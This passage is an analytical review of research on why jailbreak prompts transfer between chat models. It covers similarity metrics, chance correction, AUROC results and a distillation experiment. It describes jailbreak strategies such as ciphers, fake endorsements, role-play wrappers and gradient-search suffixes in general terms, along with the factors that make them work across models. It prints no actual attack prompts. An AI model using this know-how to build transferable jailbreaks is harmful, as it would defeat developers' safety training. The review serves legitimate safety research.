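To compare two models, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt they took the hidden representation of the last token before the reply, four fifths of the way through the layers, and linked the prompt to the 100 others whose representations were closest. This gives one set of links per model, $G_1$ and $G_2$. The similarity of the models is the number of links in both sets divided by the number of distinct links in either:

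$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}.$$

In an example with four prompts and one neighbour per prompt, the first model links 1→2, 2→1, 3→4 and 4→3, and the second links 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→3. The models share three of the five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

This measure works for models with different tokenisers and vectors of different lengths, because researchers never compare one model's vectors with the other's. Rotating all of a model's vectors or doubling their length leaves its links unchanged.

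Huh and colleagues use a slightly different score, the average share of a prompt's neighbours that are the same in both models, which is 0.75 in the example. A share of $s$ corresponds to $s/(2-s)$ on the scale that Angell and colleagues use, so scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable. When Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models, the score reached only 0.16, which would be about 0.09 on the other scale. They leave open whether 0.16 means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

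*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected share of common neighbours between two unrelated models is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $n$ the number of inputs. This chance level is about 0.01 for the 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs used in the paper's repetition of the language and vision experiment. A score of 0.16 is therefore far above chance, although about five in six neighbours still differ.

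Many other similarity measures have a much higher chance level. Centred kernel alignment, a popular one, compares all the pairwise relations between inputs at once. Its chance level grows with the length of the vectors relative to the number of inputs, so larger models can look more alike only because their vectors are longer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 40 and 80 layers have 3,200 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and deeper models have more.

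To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that each image went with the wrong caption, then recalculated the score, including the search for the best layers. They repeated this to find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score as

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

The correction turns a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 into (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20. Centred kernel alignment between language and vision models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

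This helps the case made by Angell and colleagues, who used the measure that held up. With 100 neighbours among 10,000 prompts, unrelated models would score only about 0.005 on their scale, and the scores Angell and colleagues report are 0.28 or higher. They also compared models at one fixed relative depth rather than searching for the best pair of layers. However, they chose that depth because it predicted transfer best, which may make the relation between similarity and transfer look somewhat stronger than at a depth chosen in advance.

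Gröger and colleagues also found that models converged on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Distance matters for suffix triggers because a suffix has to move a request far enough from refusal. Two models could have the same neighbours for every harmless prompt and still differ in how far a given suffix moves a harmful one.

### What similarity predicted across 20 models

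Angell and colleagues tested 20 open chat models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They then collected ten replies to each prompt from each model, about two million in total. An automated judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

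Scoring ten replies to each prompt is a real improvement on scoring the usual one. For nearly a fifth of the prompts, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1, so a single reply could have suggested either complete safety or complete failure.

The researchers define a prompt's strength on the source model as the average of its ten scores. On the target model, they count the prompt as a success if its best score is at least 0.5. This definition is generous, because if each reply has a one in ten chance of being harmful, at least one of ten will be harmful about 65% of the time.

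To measure how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target model, they use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that failed. Suppose prompts with strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 succeed on the target, and prompts with strengths of 0.6 and 0.1 fail. The success is stronger in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that strength predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that every success was stronger than every failure.

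The AUROC measures whether the jailbreaks that work on the target tend to be the stronger ones on the source, not how many transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts work on a target, but they are the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1.

Pairs of highly similar models always had a high AUROC. Some pairs with low similarity had a high AUROC too, so similarity may be enough for transfer but isn't necessary. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer.

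The mix of prompts could explain why some pairs of dissimilar models had a high AUROC. Several strategies encode the request in a cipher, and a model that can't decode it won't give a useful answer. These prompts are weak on most source models and fail on most targets, which raises the AUROC for many pairs regardless of how similar the models are. Calculating the AUROC separately for each strategy would remove this effect.

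For models with at least 14 billion parameters, the relation was tighter and roughly linear. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that it gets stronger with scale. But only six of their models are that large, which makes 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The full set is also smaller than the 380 pairs they report, because they count each pair in both directions but average the two, which leaves 190 distinct results.

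Averaging also hides any difference between the two directions of transfer. For example, suffixes from Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen 2.5 better than Qwen's did to Llama. Similarity is the same in both directions, so this difference must come from the strength of the jailbreak or the firmness of the target's refusals.

The most serious alternative explanation is that jailbreaks transfer between models because they belong to the same family. Angell noted in his talk that models from the same family are more similar to one another, and that they may share training data or have learned from one another. They probably also share much of their safety training. If that shared safety training is why jailbreaks transfer within families, similarity would predict transfer without causing it. Angell himself raised the possibility that similarity is only a proxy. A simple check would be to look only at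 pairs from different families, though those pairs cover a narrower range of similarity.

A listener at the talk suggested a counterexample using one Llama model before and after refusal training. The two versions would represent harmless prompts almost identically but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell answered that harmless prompts are a weaker basis for comparison, so finding a correlation with them is a stronger result. This is a fair defence of the correlation, and using harmless prompts keeps the refusal mechanism out of the measurement, but it doesn't answer the counterexample. Angell accepted that someone could construct one.

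Vicuna-7B and Llama2-7B-Chat may be a real example of a highly similar pair with weak transfer, at least for suffixes. They have the same base model, but triggers that worked well on Vicuna failed on Llama 2. They would count as highly similar if they turned out to have mostly the same neighbours, but neither was among the 20 models.

### Making two models more alike

To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues trained one model on another's replies to harmless prompts, using three pairs from different families. In every pair, the trained model became more similar to the model it imitated. The largest rise was from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the share of common neighbours went from about 44% to 59%. After the training, jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model also succeeded more often on the model it had imitated.

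This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the researchers changed similarity on purpose and transfer changed in the predicted direction. Surprisingly, harmless replies were enough. These replies didn't show how the imitated model handles harmful requests, so the trained model can't simply have copied its refusals. Vicuna's training conversations with ChatGPT, by contrast, may have included refusals.

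The training changed more than similarity. The trained model presumably also picked up the other model's wording and style, either of which could have affected transfer. The researchers also added refusals that the model had written before the training to the training data, so that it wouldn't lose its safety behaviour. And the rise in transfer didn't closely follow the rise in similarity during training. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. That may be right, but we would also see this mismatch if something other than similarity had caused the rise in transfer.

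Another problem is that, at each stage, they counted only the prompts that were strong on the trained model at that point. If the added refusals made that model harder to jailbreak, fewer prompts would pass the threshold, and those that did would be unusually strong and might work better on any model. Testing the same prompts on a third, unrelated model would show whether this happened. If success rose there as well, the training would have selected better jailbreaks, and similarity wouldn't be the reason for the rise.

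Training a model on replies from a larger model in the same family hardly changed how similar the two were. The researchers think this reflects a limit on how similar the smaller model can become to the larger one. These pairs could serve as a control, because the training is of the same kind but similarity hardly changes. If transfer also stayed the same, the case that similarity predicts transfer would be much stronger.

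The paper's title became bolder between versions. It was *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* in June 2025, and *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* when published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The change from "predict" to "emerges from" turns a claim of correlation into a claim of cause. The description of the training experiment, however, became more careful. In the first version, the added similarity "causally improves" transfer, while in the published abstract, increasing similarity only "systematically increases" it. The evidence fits the first title better. That title also gives jailbreak strength equal weight, which seems right, since a weak jailbreak won't transfer even between near-identical models.

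### Suffixes and other jailbreaks

Most of the 33 strategies are not universal triggers like those found by gradient search. Many rewrite each request, for example by adding a fake expert endorsement, or encode it in a cipher. Others wrap it in a readable role-play or a list of rules. Only two add suffixes from gradient searches, and these supply 626 of the 10,329 prompts. Angell also remarked that such suffixes no longer work very well on most models, so they probably account for an even smaller share of the successes. The overall correlation could be just as strong even if suffixes didn't follow the pattern at all.

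In the training experiment, Angell and colleagues also searched for suffixes on the three models before and after training, and the suffixes from the trained versions transferred better. This is direct evidence about suffixes, but each suffix was for a single request, so the result concerns transfer and not universality. They also tried only one kind of search.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that persona-style jailbreaks, which are written in natural language, transfer far more often than ciphers. It attributes this to natural language exploiting what models have in common, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. A simpler explanation is that some models can't read the cipher. In that case, the failure to transfer has little to do with how models represent what they do understand.

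The unreadable strings that Duan and colleagues made from ordinary sentences also worked on models that weren't used in the search. A string can therefore be unreadable to people without being specific to one model, so gibberish suffixes don't necessarily belong with the ciphers just because they look nothing like ordinary language.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues instead that transfer depends on where the attack enters the model. An attack on the input can transfer even between models with quite different representations, but an attack on the representations usually can't. For example, two tiny networks could each receive two numbers and output the first. Network A stores the numbers in order and outputs its first stored number, while network B stores them in reverse and outputs its second. Adding 3 to the first input raises both outputs by 3, but adding 3 to each network's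 first stored number raises only A's output.

The researchers proved this distinction for a simple case and then tested it. Attacks on the internal representations of language models jailbroke those models but did not transfer to others. In models that accept both images and text, attacks on the representations could transfer when the models' internal geometries were similar enough. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, uses this to explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer between such models. Each model converts images into vectors in its own way, so an altered image acts much like a change to the internal representations.

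A suffix trigger is text, so on this account it attacks the input and should transfer readily between models that respond to text in the same way, even if their representations differ. The many failures to transfer among chat models would then mean that the models respond differently to harmful requests, which is plausible because developers train them to refuse in different ways and to different degrees.

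The two accounts also mean different things by similarity. Swapping two coordinates changes no distances, so networks A and B have identical neighbours for every input and would get a perfect score on Angell and colleagues' measure. Yet an attack on one network's representations fails to transfer to the other. Such an attack would transfer only if both models used the same directions for the same purposes, and the neighbour score can't show whether they do.

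Similarity may still help predict whether text transfers, because models that represent inputs similarly often respond to them similarly. Tan, Wen and colleagues found in *One Leak Away* (2025) that a simple classifier using only a model's hidden representations could predict which jailbreaks would also work on versions of that model fine-tuned for other tasks.

For suffixes, there is still no evidence connecting the similarity between models to the push away from refusal, which was a strong predictor of success in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. If suffixes transfer because models have similar representations, then the same suffixes should produce more closely matching pushes in models that are more alike on harmless prompts.
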